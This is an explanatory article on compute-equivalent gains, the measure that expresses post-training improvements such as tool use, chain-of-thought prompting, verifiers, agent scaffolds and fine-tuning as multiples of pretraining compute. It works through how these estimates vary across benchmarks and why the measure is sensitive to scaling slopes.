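# Do post-training gains, measured in training compute, differ between AI capabilities?

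## What is a compute-equivalent gain?

Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict an enormous body of text by adjusting its parameters, the strengths of its internal connections. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they train the base model further on more specific material, and then often connect it to tools and other software. A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures the benefit of such later improvements as the factor by which the computation spent on pretraining would have to grow to give the same improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure to compare techniques that researchers had tested on quite different tasks.

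### What training compute buys

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). As a rule of thumb, it is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads in training. A model with 13 billion parameters that reads one trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23, and common estimates for GPT-4, from 2023, are around 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Pretraining now uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the science by more than 100 independent experts.

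A model also uses compute each time it answers a question. This inference compute is separate from training compute. If a user has a model write a hundred drafts instead of one, inference compute rises about a hundredfold and training compute does not change.

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to find out what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, MATH has high-school math competition problems, and GPQA has doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers.

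More training compute tends to raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Text from the internet contains chemistry, court rulings and computer code, and a network that predicts all of it well has to learn something of each. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) arranges models' scores on standard benchmarks in one table and looks for a few underlying dimensions that can reproduce it. Three dimensions account for about 97% of the variation, and the leading one corresponds to general capability. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found a similar result for a large collection of post-trained models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). Three dimensions covered about 95% of the variation, and only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. Extra compute therefore seems to improve mostly general ability.

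The returns to scale on a task, meaning the rise in performance for each tenfold increase in training compute, can be large on one benchmark and close to zero on another. Researchers disagree about how regular these returns are. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple power law links training FLOP to the logarithm of benchmark accuracy, provided that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) questions this regularity, noting that performance on a task sometimes falls as scale grows. Data from Zhang and colleagues suggest that both papers can be right. Larger base models quite often score below smaller ones, but the best scores that developers reach after post-training rise much more steadily with compute.

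### Ways to improve a finished model

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model after pretraining. Davidson and colleagues sort these techniques into five kinds. Tool enhancements teach the model to use external tools, such as a calculator for long multiplication. Prompting enhancements change only the text the user types, for instance by adding a few solved examples or a request to think step by step.

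Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise the model's work. A simple one has the model write a to-do list, carry out the first item, save the result and return to the list. The software around the model is called the scaffold, or sometimes the harness, and a model that acts in such a loop, with tools and a memory, is an agent. Solution choice means producing several answers and picking one. In majority voting, the system submits the most common answer, so if fifty drafts end in "5" and twenty end in "4", it submits "5". Data enhancements improve the data used for fine-tuning, which is additional training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. For example, ordinary text-cleaning software often strips the symbols out of scientific papers, and a developer who preserves them gives the model proper formulas to learn from.

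The categories overlap, since an agent typically combines a scaffold with tools and special prompts. They also differ in when they use compute. A prompt needs no further training, but it can make each answer longer, which takes more compute. Fine-tuning uses compute once, typically less than 1% of the amount used for pretraining in the 2023 survey.

That proportion no longer holds for every model. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, puts 85% of the compute behind its Composer 2.5 model into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of an open base model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Shares this large make "training compute" ambiguous, so a CEG requires a fixed definition of it. The convention is to count pretraining compute and to assume that any extra compute goes into more training on the same general mix of text, with nothing tailored to the task.

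Reasoning training came after the five-part list. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, to teach a model to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first prominent example. Reasoning training is closest to the data category, where Davidson and colleagues had already placed reinforcement learning from human feedback. But it also resembles prompting, because it builds in the step-by-step reasoning that users once had to request. It also raises inference compute, since long chains of thought take many more tokens. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the CEG to reasoning training by estimating how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match o1's scores. This estimate combines the effect of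 the training itself with that of the longer thinking it makes possible.

A model's performance on a task therefore depends on how hard someone has tried to draw out its best, which researchers call elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a tester measured and the performance better elicitation would show. Davidson and colleagues conclude that anyone who tests a model for dangerous capabilities should apply the best enhancements available and still treat the result as a lower bound, because people may find better enhancements later.

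### From points to compute

Converting these improvements into compute is useful because benchmark scores are hard to compare with one another. Ten more points on competition mathematics may not represent the same amount of progress as ten more on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and some benchmarks do not use points. Language modelling tests, for example, report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Training compute is a reasonable common unit because it affects performance on so many tasks. Its growth rate is also known, which makes the numbers easier to picture. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so an enhancement with a CEG of 5 improves performance on its benchmark roughly as much as a year of that growth would have.

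The definition has four steps:

1. Measure the score p, without the enhancement, of a model with training compute C.
2. Measure the score p\* of a model with the same training compute C and with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach p\*.
4. Divide the two amounts of compute: CEG = C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues also require training to be compute-optimal throughout. This means that the developer balances the size of the model against the quantity of training text so that less compute could not have produced the same score. Otherwise, some of the apparent gain may only reflect a poorly planned training run.

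Step 3 is the difficult one, because nobody trains a series of large models just to find C′. Sometimes a lower bound from published results is enough. If a small model with the enhancement outscores a model of the same family that had ten times its training compute and no enhancement, then C′ must be greater than the larger model's compute, so the CEG is more than 10. Otherwise, C′ can be estimated by drawing a curve through the scores of several models without the enhancement and finding the compute at which the curve reaches p\*.

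The simplest such curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that the score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in training compute:

score = a + b × log10(compute)

Here b is the returns to scale and a is a constant. Now suppose that the enhancement adds d points, so that p\* = p + d. To gain those d points by pretraining alone, the logarithm of compute must rise by d/b, and therefore

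CEG = 10^(d/b)

If ten times the training compute raises a benchmark score by 10 points and an enhancement raises it by 7, then d/b = 7/10 = 0.7. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, the enhancement is equivalent to using about five times the training compute.

Because d is in the exponent, adding points multiplies the CEG. An enhancement that brought 14 points on the same benchmark, instead of 7, would have a CEG of about 25. The CEG also depends on b as much as on d. If tenfold compute brought 20 points instead of 10, the original 7-point gain would have a CEG of only 2.2, and if it brought 5 points, the CEG would be 25. A high CEG can therefore mean that the enhancement raises the score a lot or that more pretraining raises it very little.

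An example from Davidson and colleagues shows how rough the inputs can be. In a system for mathematics, a second model, the verifier, grades candidate solutions. Training the verifier on human judgements of each reasoning step, not just on whether the final answer was right, added about 8 points. With the older method, a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher than the smaller model. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, 8 points correspond to 200^(8/20), or a factor of about 8. But this estimate relies on only two models, which are too few to test whether the relationship is linear.

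With more data, the line usually turns out to be part of an S-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues found that the best post-trained scores follow such a curve when plotted against the logarithm of pretraining compute, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off near the ceiling. Epoch AI also fitted an S-curve in its work on reasoning models. The straight-line formula works well enough in the middle of the curve but becomes misleading towards either end, where b shrinks.

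A CEG can also be defined as the compute that a developer saves by using an improvement, rather than the extra compute that a model without it would need. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses this definition for improvements in the training method and makes the factor a function of scale, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The two definitions agree only if the factor is the same at every scale, and it often is not. For example, step-by-step prompting typically helps large models more than small ones. A CEG is therefore specific to a benchmark, a family of models and an amount of compute.

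### One benchmark and the whole model

A CEG of 5 on one benchmark does not make a model equivalent to one trained with five times the compute. The model with more compute would probably be somewhat better at chemistry, translation, law and programming alike. A model that has learned to use a calculator gets better at problems that involve arithmetic but not at translation. Davidson and colleagues note that some enhancements are fairly general, such as agent scaffolds, which can help with planning and correcting errors in many fields, but that many enhancements help only in a narrow domain.

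There is some direct evidence that the benefit of post-training depends on the kind of task. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the best post-trained models at similar levels of pretraining compute. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that depends heavily on knowledge, the base models scored close to the best post-trained models. On the hardest MATH problems and a test of following instructions, they scored far lower. These gaps are measured in points, so calculating a CEG for each task would also require knowing how quickly its scores rise with pretraining compute. Where scores rise quickly, a large gap in points corresponds to only a modest CEG.

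Governments, however, worry about misuse rather than knowledge tests and school mathematics. The misuse risks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* examines include cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation. The skills behind them, such as finding a flaw in a program, troubleshooting a laboratory procedure and changing a stranger's mind, have little obvious in common, so fine-tuning or a better scaffold might greatly improve one and barely affect another. If the factor is about the same for coding, hacking, biology and persuasion, post-training acts much like a larger training run and improves every capability together. If it differs widely, two models with identical pretraining could end up with quite different dangerous skills, depending on what their developers or users did afterwards.

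## How large were the first estimates, and how much did they vary by task?

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they surveyed had a CEG above 5, and many had one above 20. In a summary published with the survey, they put the typical value between 5 and 30 on relevant benchmarks. Few of the techniques helped on every task. Teaching a model to use tools improved arithmetic as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold would, but it didn't improve translation. Extra training on scientific papers had a CEG of about 5 on an easy maths benchmark and, on one rough estimate, 1,700 on a hard one.

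Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took each technique's scores from one paper, usually the one that introduced it. When a small model with the technique had beaten a larger model without it, they used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. If a benchmark had several such pairs, they normally used the one with the highest ratio. When the small model scored below the larger one, they either made a rough estimate from a close score or fitted a curve. The resulting figures are probably biased upward, because researchers who introduce a technique have reason to report benchmarks on which it does well.

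The techniques required little compute compared with pretraining. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the pretraining compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose compute cost an estimated $50 million, those shares would correspond to about $500,000 and $5,000. Most techniques left inference compute unchanged, but some multiplied the compute per answer by up to about 100, and one by about 200. None of these figures include human labour, which could be considerable. The maths verifier trained on human judgements of each step needed 800,000 of them, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

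### Tools and retrieval

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. They first gave GPT-J a handful of examples and had it insert possible tool calls into ordinary web pages. They ran every call and kept only those whose results made the next words on the page easier to predict. Then they fine-tuned GPT-J on the pages with the remaining calls. When the finished model, Toolformer, writes a call, software pauses generation, runs the tool and inserts the result.

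On three sets of maths word problems, Toolformer solved 29% to 44%, compared with 5% to 10% for GPT-J and 10% to 20% for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on these problems is more than 20. Toolformer also beat GPT-3 at answering questions about dates and at completing statements of fact, where it nearly always consulted the question-answering system.

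The gain was smaller on general knowledge questions. Schick and colleagues switched off the question-answering system because it would have made these questions trivial, so Toolformer relied on the search engine instead. Toolformer beat OPT-66B, which used about seven times as much training compute, but not GPT-3. The CEG is therefore above 7 and probably below 20. Schick and colleagues partly blame the search engine, which often returned poor matches. Toolformer also could not rephrase a query or browse through several results.

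The translation benchmark paired an English passage with a question about it in one of six other languages. The translator raised Toolformer's score in all six, but fine-tuning on web pages had weakened GPT-J in several of them, and Toolformer was not consistently better than the original GPT-J. In German, for example, GPT-J scored 16.5% and Toolformer with its translator scored 13.5%. Davidson and colleagues count the translation result as no gain.

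Date questions are a case where a high CEG reveals little about the effects of pretraining. Some ask what day of the week it was 30 days ago, which requires knowing today's date, and a model can't learn that from any amount of pretraining. GPT-3 scored 0.8% on these questions, less than the much smaller GPT-J. The "more than 20" figure only reflects how much more compute was used to train the largest model in the comparison.

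Retrieval lets a model draw on text from an external database. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, a model that reads text in chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, the system searches a database for similar passages and gives them to the model, along with the text that followed them in the original document, to help it predict what comes next. Developers can add retrieval to a pretrained model by freezing its existing parameters and training only the new connections, which takes less than 3.3% of the pretraining compute. Inference then takes less than 10% more compute.

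Davidson and colleagues compared models with retrieval added in this way against ordinary models on four datasets. On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, the smallest model with retrieval (172 million parameters) beat the largest without it (7.5 billion). Both were trained on the same number of tokens, so the CEG is the ratio of their parameter counts, about 43. On C4, a collection of web pages, the same method gave CEGs of 8 and 17 for two sizes of model. Retrieval gave almost no gain on Curation Corpus, a set of article summaries, or on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage.

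This spread comes mainly from what the database contains. A summary in Curation Corpus uses only information from the article the model is given, so other documents add little. They help much more on Wikitext103, because the web contains many pages that resemble its articles or partly copy them. In a separate test, Borgeaud and colleagues found that perplexity on Wikitext103 fell from 23.0 without retrieval to 19.0 with Wikipedia as the database, and to 3.9 with all 1.8 trillion tokens of their collection. They attribute part of that last drop to overlap between the test articles and the database.

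### Prompts

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested few-shot prompting on dozens of tasks. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language comprehension tasks, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with examples beat the 175-billion-parameter model without any, so the CEG is more than 26. On CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) and PIQA (questions about everyday physics), the 6.7-billion-parameter model with examples beat only the 13-billion-parameter model without them, for a CEG of about 2. The longer prompts made inference take 5 to 50 times as much compute.

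Scores also varied widely between the tasks averaged in SuperGLUE. With 32 examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 92% on choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, but only 49%, no better than guessing, on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Results were even more uneven on the word puzzles in the same paper. Examples raised GPT-3's score from 8% to 67% at removing stray characters from a word, but its score at reading a word backwards stayed below 1%.

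Chain-of-thought prompting also uses solved examples, but with the reasoning written out. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight such examples and used them on several sets of maths problems. Scores did not improve when a row of dots replaced the reasoning in the examples, so extra tokens alone were not enough. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either, so the model apparently has to write the steps first and then build its answer on them. Writing out the steps made answers up to ten times as long.

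Wei and colleagues tested the method on Google's PaLM models, which makes the calculation of a CEG easy to follow. All the PaLM models read 780 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token, the two larger ones took

- 6 × 62 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP
- 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The number of tokens cancels out, so the ratio is 540/62, or 8.7. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps, the 62-billion-parameter model solved 9.6% with ordinary prompts and 29.9% with chain of thought. The 540-billion-parameter model solved 17.9% with ordinary prompts. The smaller model with chain of thought beat the larger one without it, so the CEG is at least 8.7, which Davidson and colleagues round to 9.

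For tasks where the smaller model did not catch up, the straight-line formula gives a rough value. On questions about dates, chain of thought added 14.9 points to the 62-billion-parameter model's score, while moving to the larger model added 19.2. The CEG is then 8.7^(14.9/19.2), or about 5. The same calculation gives about 3 on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, and 1.6 on CommonsenseQA. On SVAMP, another set of maths word problems, chain of thought slightly lowered the 62-billion-parameter model's score, so the CEG is below 1. All these values come from one model and one prompting method.

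The highest estimate for chain of thought comes from a toy task in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Ada Lovelace" becomes "ae". With chain of thought, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM solved more than 18% of these problems, while the 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 7.6% with ordinary prompts. This gives a CEG of more than 67. However, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 2.6% with ordinary prompts, so 67 times the compute had raised the score by only five points. Wei and colleagues expected chain of thought to help most on hard problems with several steps, in large models, and where scores barely rise with scale. The last condition would produce a high CEG even if the gain in points were modest.

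Davidson and colleagues later re-estimated the CEG of chain of thought using newer models with 52 and 175 billion parameters, and found much lower values. These ranged from 1.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. A set of algebra problems gave a meaningless figure because the larger model scored below the smaller one. Most of these tasks involved little mathematics, which partly explains the drop. The first estimates were also too high because the largest PaLM model had been trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was.

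### Choosing among many attempts

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used this to improve GPT-3's performance on GSM8K. They fine-tuned one copy of the model to write solutions and had it attempt each of 7,500 training problems 100 times. They then trained a second copy, the verifier, to predict which attempts reached the right answer. On a new problem, the first copy writes 100 solutions and the system submits the one the verifier rates highest.

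With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to write solutions. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as similar to making the model 30 times larger, and Davidson and colleagues put the CEG at more than 26. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the pretraining compute, but writing and grading 100 solutions raises the compute needed for each answer about 200-fold. With small training sets, Cobbe and colleagues found no advantage from verification. Scores also fell when the model wrote more than about 400 solutions per problem, probably because the search began to find wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

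Programming problems often come with example tests, which provide a first check that takes little compute. AlphaCode, the system described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), writes a very large number of programs per problem and discards those that fail the example tests. It then runs the rest on additional inputs, groups programs that behave alike and submits one from each of the ten largest groups. AlphaCode performed about as well as the median competitor on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

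Davidson and colleagues looked at six refinements to a simpler version of this system, which picked its ten submissions at random from the programs that passed. With all six, a model with about 300 million parameters solved 7.5% of the problems when given 1,000 attempts at each. Without them, a model with about 1 billion parameters solved 6.7%. The larger model was also trained on more text and used about six times as much training compute, so the CEG is about 6. The survey lists the refinements as a way of choosing solutions, but five of the six changed the fine-tuning. Only grouping the programs affected selection, and it did not help at 1,000 attempts. With the other five in place, the larger model scored 12.4% without grouping and 12.2% with it. Increasing the number of attempts helped far more. With a million attempts instead of a thousand, the smallest model beat one with about 100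 times its training compute.

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) also explores many possibilities, but one step at a time. A scaffold has the model propose several next steps, test them (for example, by running the code), and estimate how promising each one is. It then continues from the best one and gives the model notes on what went wrong in the others. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary few-shot prompts. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much training compute, so the CEG is more than 10. LATS can try five options at each of eight levels and calls the model twice for each option, for up to 80 calls per problem.

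On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the estimated gain from LATS was equivalent to about 400 times the training compute. LATS scored 71, 39 points more than a simpler agent, while GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, 39 points correspond to a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. Davidson and colleagues consider this estimate very uncertain because it rests on only two models.

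Most other agents in the survey had no CEG. Voyager, for example, used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, and another agent planned chemical syntheses and operated laboratory equipment. A bare language model cannot do either task, however much compute goes into its pretraining, so these agents' gains cannot be expressed as extra pretraining compute.

### Further training

Fine-tuning produced both the largest estimates in the survey and some of the smallest. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on technical text. That text kept the mathematical notation that ordinary text-cleaning removes. The further training took about 10% of the compute used for pretraining, more than any other technique in the survey.

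On MATH and on university-level science problems (OCWCourses), the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. On two easier benchmarks, GSM8K and the science questions in MMLU, even the 62-billion-parameter Minerva did slightly worse than the same PaLM model, which puts the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) below 9. Davidson and colleagues then fitted straight lines to estimate the CEG for each benchmark, and got about 5 for both of the easier ones, 67 for OCWCourses and 1,700 for MATH.

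Majority voting among many solutions widened the differences between tasks, raising the estimate only from 5 to 6 on GSM8K, but from 67 to 2,400 on OCWCourses and from 1,700 to 1.2 million on MATH. Davidson and colleagues call some of these values implausibly high and suspect that the scores do not grow in a straight line. The improvement in MATH scores was still large. According to *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026), Minerva solved about 50% of MATH, compared with roughly 7% for earlier models.

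The low figure for GSM8K also applies only to the fine-tuning. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from fine-tuned GPT-3 models that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. Minerva, with at most 540 billion parameters, reached 78.5% the following year. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* attributes Minerva's gains largely to chain-of-thought prompting and to choosing among several answers.

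InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, was an early version of the training that turns a base model into an assistant. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 examples of people following instructions. It then had people compare answers, trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, and used those predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. The whole process took about 0.3% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

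Judged by human raters' preferences, the first stage of training improved the model more than a 30-fold increase in size would have, and the second stage more than a further 130-fold increase. Together these give a CEG of over 3,900. Davidson and colleagues consider this estimate too optimistic, because the model was trained to satisfy exactly the preferences that the raters then expressed. On summarising texts and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3, which gives a CEG of more than 130. Performance on many other language benchmarks improved little or not at all.

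Two other uses of fine-tuning had more ordinary results. In one, a model wrote its own programming puzzles and solutions, and the developers fine-tuned it on the solutions that worked when run. This gave a CEG of more than 22 on programming. In the other, Microsoft trained Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of benchmarks, for a CEG of about 10. This method needs a stronger model to produce the answers, so it cannot improve the best model available.

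### Differences between tasks and between techniques

The table gives the survey's highest and lowest usable estimates for each main technique. It leaves out the rough values worked out above for chain of thought. It shows fine-tuning compute as a share of pretraining compute, and inference compute as a multiple of inference compute without the technique.

| Technique | Best task | Worst task | Fine-tuning | Inference |
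|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, maths, dates: >20 | Translation: no gain | 0.1% | ×1 |
| Retrieval (RETRO) | Wikitext103: 43 | Curation Corpus, LAMBADA: almost none | <3.3% | <×1.1 |
| Few-shot prompting | SuperGLUE: >26 | CoQA, PIQA: 2 | None | ×5–50 |
| Chain of thought | Joining letters: >67 | MMLU, newer models: 1.2 | None | ×10 |
| Verification | GSM8K: >26 | No second benchmark | 0.05% | ×200 |
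| AlphaCode refinements | Contest problems: 6 | No second benchmark | 0.45% | <×2 |
| LATS agent | HotpotQA: 400 | HumanEval: >10 | None | ×80 |
| Minerva fine-tuning | MATH: 1,700 | GSM8K, MMLU science: 5 | 10% | ×1 |
| InstructGPT | Rater preference: >3,900 | Many language benchmarks: no gain | 0.3% | ×1 |

The estimates often varied as much by task as by technique. On GSM8K, they were about 5 for Minerva's fine-tuning, about 9 for chain of thought and more than 26 for verification, so the highest was about five times the lowest. For Minerva's fine-tuning alone, the estimate for MATH was more than 300 times the one for GSM8K, although both benchmarks consist of maths problems. A single figure for fine-tuning or for mathematics would therefore be misleading.

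TruthfulQA is an exception, because gains there varied widely by technique. Chain of thought had a CEG of 1.4, while InstructGPT had a CEG of more than 130. The highest CEG, more than 220, came from combining WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could use a web browser, with choosing the best of several answers.

Estimates were high mostly where a technique supplied something specific that the task needed, such as a calculation, a similar passage or a written-out intermediate step. They were lower for commonsense questions and reading comprehension. But this pattern rests on a few benchmarks per technique, and many of the values are only lower bounds. A bound of 26 or 67 often reflects which model sizes a developer happened to train, so it cannot show that one technique is better than another. Some of the extreme values may also come from flat scaling curves and poorly matched models rather than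 real differences between tasks.

The survey also predates reasoning training and much else that developers now do after pretraining, and its agents were weak by later standards. In one evaluation it cites, agents could search a computer's files for a password but could not set up a Bitcoin wallet. It has no CEG for hacking or for work in biology, and it describes the chemistry agent without estimating its CEG. It also doesn't cover any social skill measured by its effect on people. The closest example is the rating of InstructGPT, in which people chose the answers they preferred, but nobody tested whether an answer had changed anyone's mind.

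## How much of the variation comes from the measure itself?

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends as much on the returns to scale (the slope of the scaling line) as on the points an enhancement adds. Suppose an enhancement adds 6 points on each of two benchmarks. If ten times the pretraining compute adds 10 points on the first benchmark, the CEG there is 10^(6/10), or about 4. If it adds only 2 points on the second, the CEG there is 10^(6/2), or 1,000. The CEGs differ by a factor of about 250 only because extra pretraining compute raises the second score more slowly.

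The figure of 1,000 correctly indicates that gaining those 6 points through pretraining would be very expensive, which is useful to a developer dividing a budget. But it is a poor guide to how much the model has improved. Lifland, Becker and Campos conclude in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* that a very high CEG is weak evidence of high performance and substantial evidence that scaling has slowed down.

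### Minerva's factor of 1.2 million

The largest estimate in the 2023 survey was 1.2 million, for Minerva with majority voting on MATH. On GSM8K, the same system had a CEG of 6. Yet the scores that Lewkowycz and colleagues report rose by almost the same amount on both benchmarks:

| | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| Minerva, 8 billion parameters, majority voting | 25.4% | 28.4% |
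| Gain in points | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| Points PaLM gains per tenfold compute | about 4 | about 29 |
| Estimated CEG | 1,200,000 | 6 |

The GSM8K estimate is well supported, because Minerva's 28.4% lies between the scores of two PaLM models, 4.1% and 33.0%. Any reasonable curve through those two scores gives a CEG of about 6. On MATH, even the largest PaLM solved only 8.8%, so Davidson and colleagues had to extend their line far beyond the data to reach 25.4%. Taken literally, the result implies that a PaLM model would need about 5 × 10^28 FLOP of training compute to solve a quarter of MATH, more than 2,000 times the common estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

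PaLM's MATH scores probably lie on the flat early part of an S-curve, where a straight line underestimates later progress. Fitting a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, to the same scores with a ceiling of 100% gives a CEG of roughly 1,000. Changing the curve cuts the difference between the two benchmarks from a factor of 200,000 to less than 200, though even the lower figure depends on extrapolation.

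### Uncertain slopes

Since the slope is in the exponent, an error in it changes the CEG by a larger factor when the CEG is large. If the true slope were 25% steeper than the estimate, the logarithm of the CEG would fall by a fifth. An estimate of 6 would fall to about 4, and an estimate of 1.2 million to about 73,000.

Errors of that size are easy to make. Lifland and colleagues found GPT-4 scores from 67% to 87% on the HumanEval programming problems in four papers, all without solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 scored 48% and probably took about a tenth of the training compute, so the gain from a tenfold increase in compute is between 19 and 39 points. An enhancement that added 20 points would have a CEG of 11 with the lowest GPT-4 score and about 3 with the highest.

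Scores often do not follow a straight line. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a meta-analysis, found a close linear fit in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. On some tasks, scores fall before recovering as models grow. Better metrics reduce this irregularity but do not remove it, according to the review of the field in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026).

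If scores stay flat as compute grows, no amount of pretraining matches the enhanced model and the CEG is infinite. If scores fall, the formula gives a meaningless result. For example, the survey's later estimates give chain of thought a CEG of 0.05 on algebra problems, equivalent to a 95% cut in training compute, even though the technique raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

### Unequal comparisons

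The slope can also be wrong because the larger model performed poorly for its training compute. The largest PaLM, which inflated the survey's first estimates for chain of thought, was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, against about 90 for the smallest and a usual recommendation of about 20. Minerva's estimates use the same baseline, so they are probably too high as well. The chain-of-thought estimates from newer models are lower but also uncertain, because each relies on a line through two models that Davidson and colleagues had to assume were trained on the same amount of text. The CEG would instead be too low if a well-balanced large model were compared with a small one trained on too much text for its size.

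Comparing models from different families also adds noise. The survey does this for two of its 13 estimates, Toolformer and Orca. Orca's CEG of about 10 comes from a comparison with ChatGPT, whose training compute is not public. Davidson and colleagues assumed it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and took a midpoint. Even when compute is known, differences in how well developers use it affect the comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A difference that large can hide an enhancement's effect or be mistaken for one.

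When a method's inventors choose the benchmarks, they can distort the slope as well as the gain. They are more likely to include a larger model for comparison when it does badly, which happens on benchmarks where scale helps little. Davidson and colleagues warn that the highest CEGs in their survey may reflect weak returns to scale and may not carry over to other datasets.

Limits on scores cause a different problem. Suppose that tenfold compute always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. It would raise a model from 5% to 17%, from 50% to 80%, or from 95% to 98.7%, so an enhancement with a CEG of 10 would add 12 points, 30 points or fewer than 4, depending on where the model started. The CEG is fairer than raw points here because it is the same in all three cases, but near the ceiling it becomes very sensitive to noise. If the model that started at 95% reached 99.7% instead of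 98.7%, its CEG would be over 100.

The CEG has no meaning for tasks that a bare model cannot attempt. Lifland and colleagues doubt that even a future GPT-6 without internet access could beat GPT-4 with access on tasks that require acting online. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing a better agent with a simpler one instead. The slope should then come from agents as well. In the survey's estimate of 400 for the LATS agent on HotpotQA, the 39-point gain was the difference between two agents, but the slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answering without a scaffold. If agents gained 25 points from tenfold compute, the CEG would be 36.

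### Gains that depend on scale

Reporting a single CEG also means assuming that an enhancement is equivalent to the same multiple of training compute for small and large models. Suppose a model trained with 10^23 FLOP scores 20 points without an enhancement and 30 with it. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the plain model's score and 15 to the enhanced model's. The plain model would need 10^24 FLOP to reach 30, so the CEG is 10 by the "extra compute needed to match" definition. The enhanced model could reach 20 with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so the CEG is 4.6 by the "compute saved" definition. For models trained with 10^24 FLOP, the two CEGs would be 32 and 10.

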